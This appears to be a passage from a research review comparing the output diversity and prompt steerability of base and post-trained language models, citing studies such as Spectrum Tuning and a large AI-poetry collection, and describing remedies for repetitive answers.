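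Other comparisons find the same gap. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) sampled ten answers to each of 200 factual questions and grouped them by shared word pairs. The ten answers formed an average of 9.26 groups for Qwen3-14B's base model and 3.58 for the post-trained version. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) found that base models also wrote more varied continuations of Reddit discussions than post-trained ones.

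*The Alignment Tax* concludes that alignment, not pretraining, causes the sameness. But a base model can give varied answers to one prompt and still show a habit under another. A fairer test would also put "Sure! Happy to help." before the base model's answers.

Some of the variety in base models' output also comes from invalid answers. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 22 tasks with many acceptable answers that a program could check. Given only a description of the task, base models produced valid answers less than 20% of the time. Out of 100 attempts, they averaged 5.8 distinct valid answers, compared with 11.7 for post-trained models. Given three examples and no description, base models averaged 37.2 and post-trained models 21.5. Base models do have a wider range of good answers, but they need examples to produce them.

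### When chatbots vary and how far prompts can steer them

Post-trained models still have much of this range. In their collection of 1.1 million poems, Matthews and Hamilton found that each model used between 3,794 and 6,929 different words in nearby rhymes. But the most common 1% of rhyming pairs accounted for 31% to 50% of all uses, compared with 12% in a much smaller collection of published human poems.

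Poems on the same subject shared the most vocabulary when they were haiku, with an average overlap of 0.159 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the least when they were couplets, with an average of 0.082. Asked for a haiku about prison, an Olmo model began "Cold stone walls confine" and a Llama model began "Cold steel walls confine".

Matthews and Hamilton conclude that models' responses come close to human variety when the request is unusual, and they advise users to ask for something specific. This fits the latent-habit explanation, since an unusual request is less likely to have a stock answer. But they compared poetic forms and models, not common and unusual requests, so the advice still needs a direct test.

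Prompts may also become less effective as post-training continues. Dierking and colleagues trained models to favor one side of questions about cultural values, such as individualism over collectivism. The models soon took that side by default, and with more training they increasingly failed to answer from the other side even when told to. On most of the questions where this happened, they also failed a separate test of matching each answer to the view it expressed. Instructions kept working for longer in free-form answers, and some models that chose the wrong option could still argue for the requested view in their own words.

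A little extra training on matching answers to viewpoints restored the lost ability, raising the share of questions on which a Llama model followed instructions for either side from near zero to over 90%. The two kinds of prompt had similar wording, which may account for some of the gain. A user who wants an unusual metaphor should have an easier time, because ordinary post-training is rarely so one-sided. But the rewordings Schaeffer and colleagues tried made the most common idea only somewhat less dominant.

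Examples in the prompt also have less effect after post-training. Sorensen and colleagues tested how well models adapt to examples, for instance by having them predict a person's next survey answer from earlier ones. Post-training significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7.

Spectrum tuning, a proposed remedy, fine-tunes a base model on many different answers to the same description. Given only a description, the resulting models averaged 36.7 distinct valid answers per 100 attempts. For models that had already been through ordinary post-training, it raised the average from 11.7 to 33.4. Developers can therefore keep a latent habit from dominating a model's answers without repeating pretraining.

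The gains were less consistent for chat. On one set of 100 open-ended requests, a spectrum-tuned Gemma model gave more answers that were both acceptable and different from each other than either its base model or the ordinary chat version. On another set, where many requests included limits such as "In five words", it did better than the chat version but only about as well as the base model, and its answers often broke the limits.
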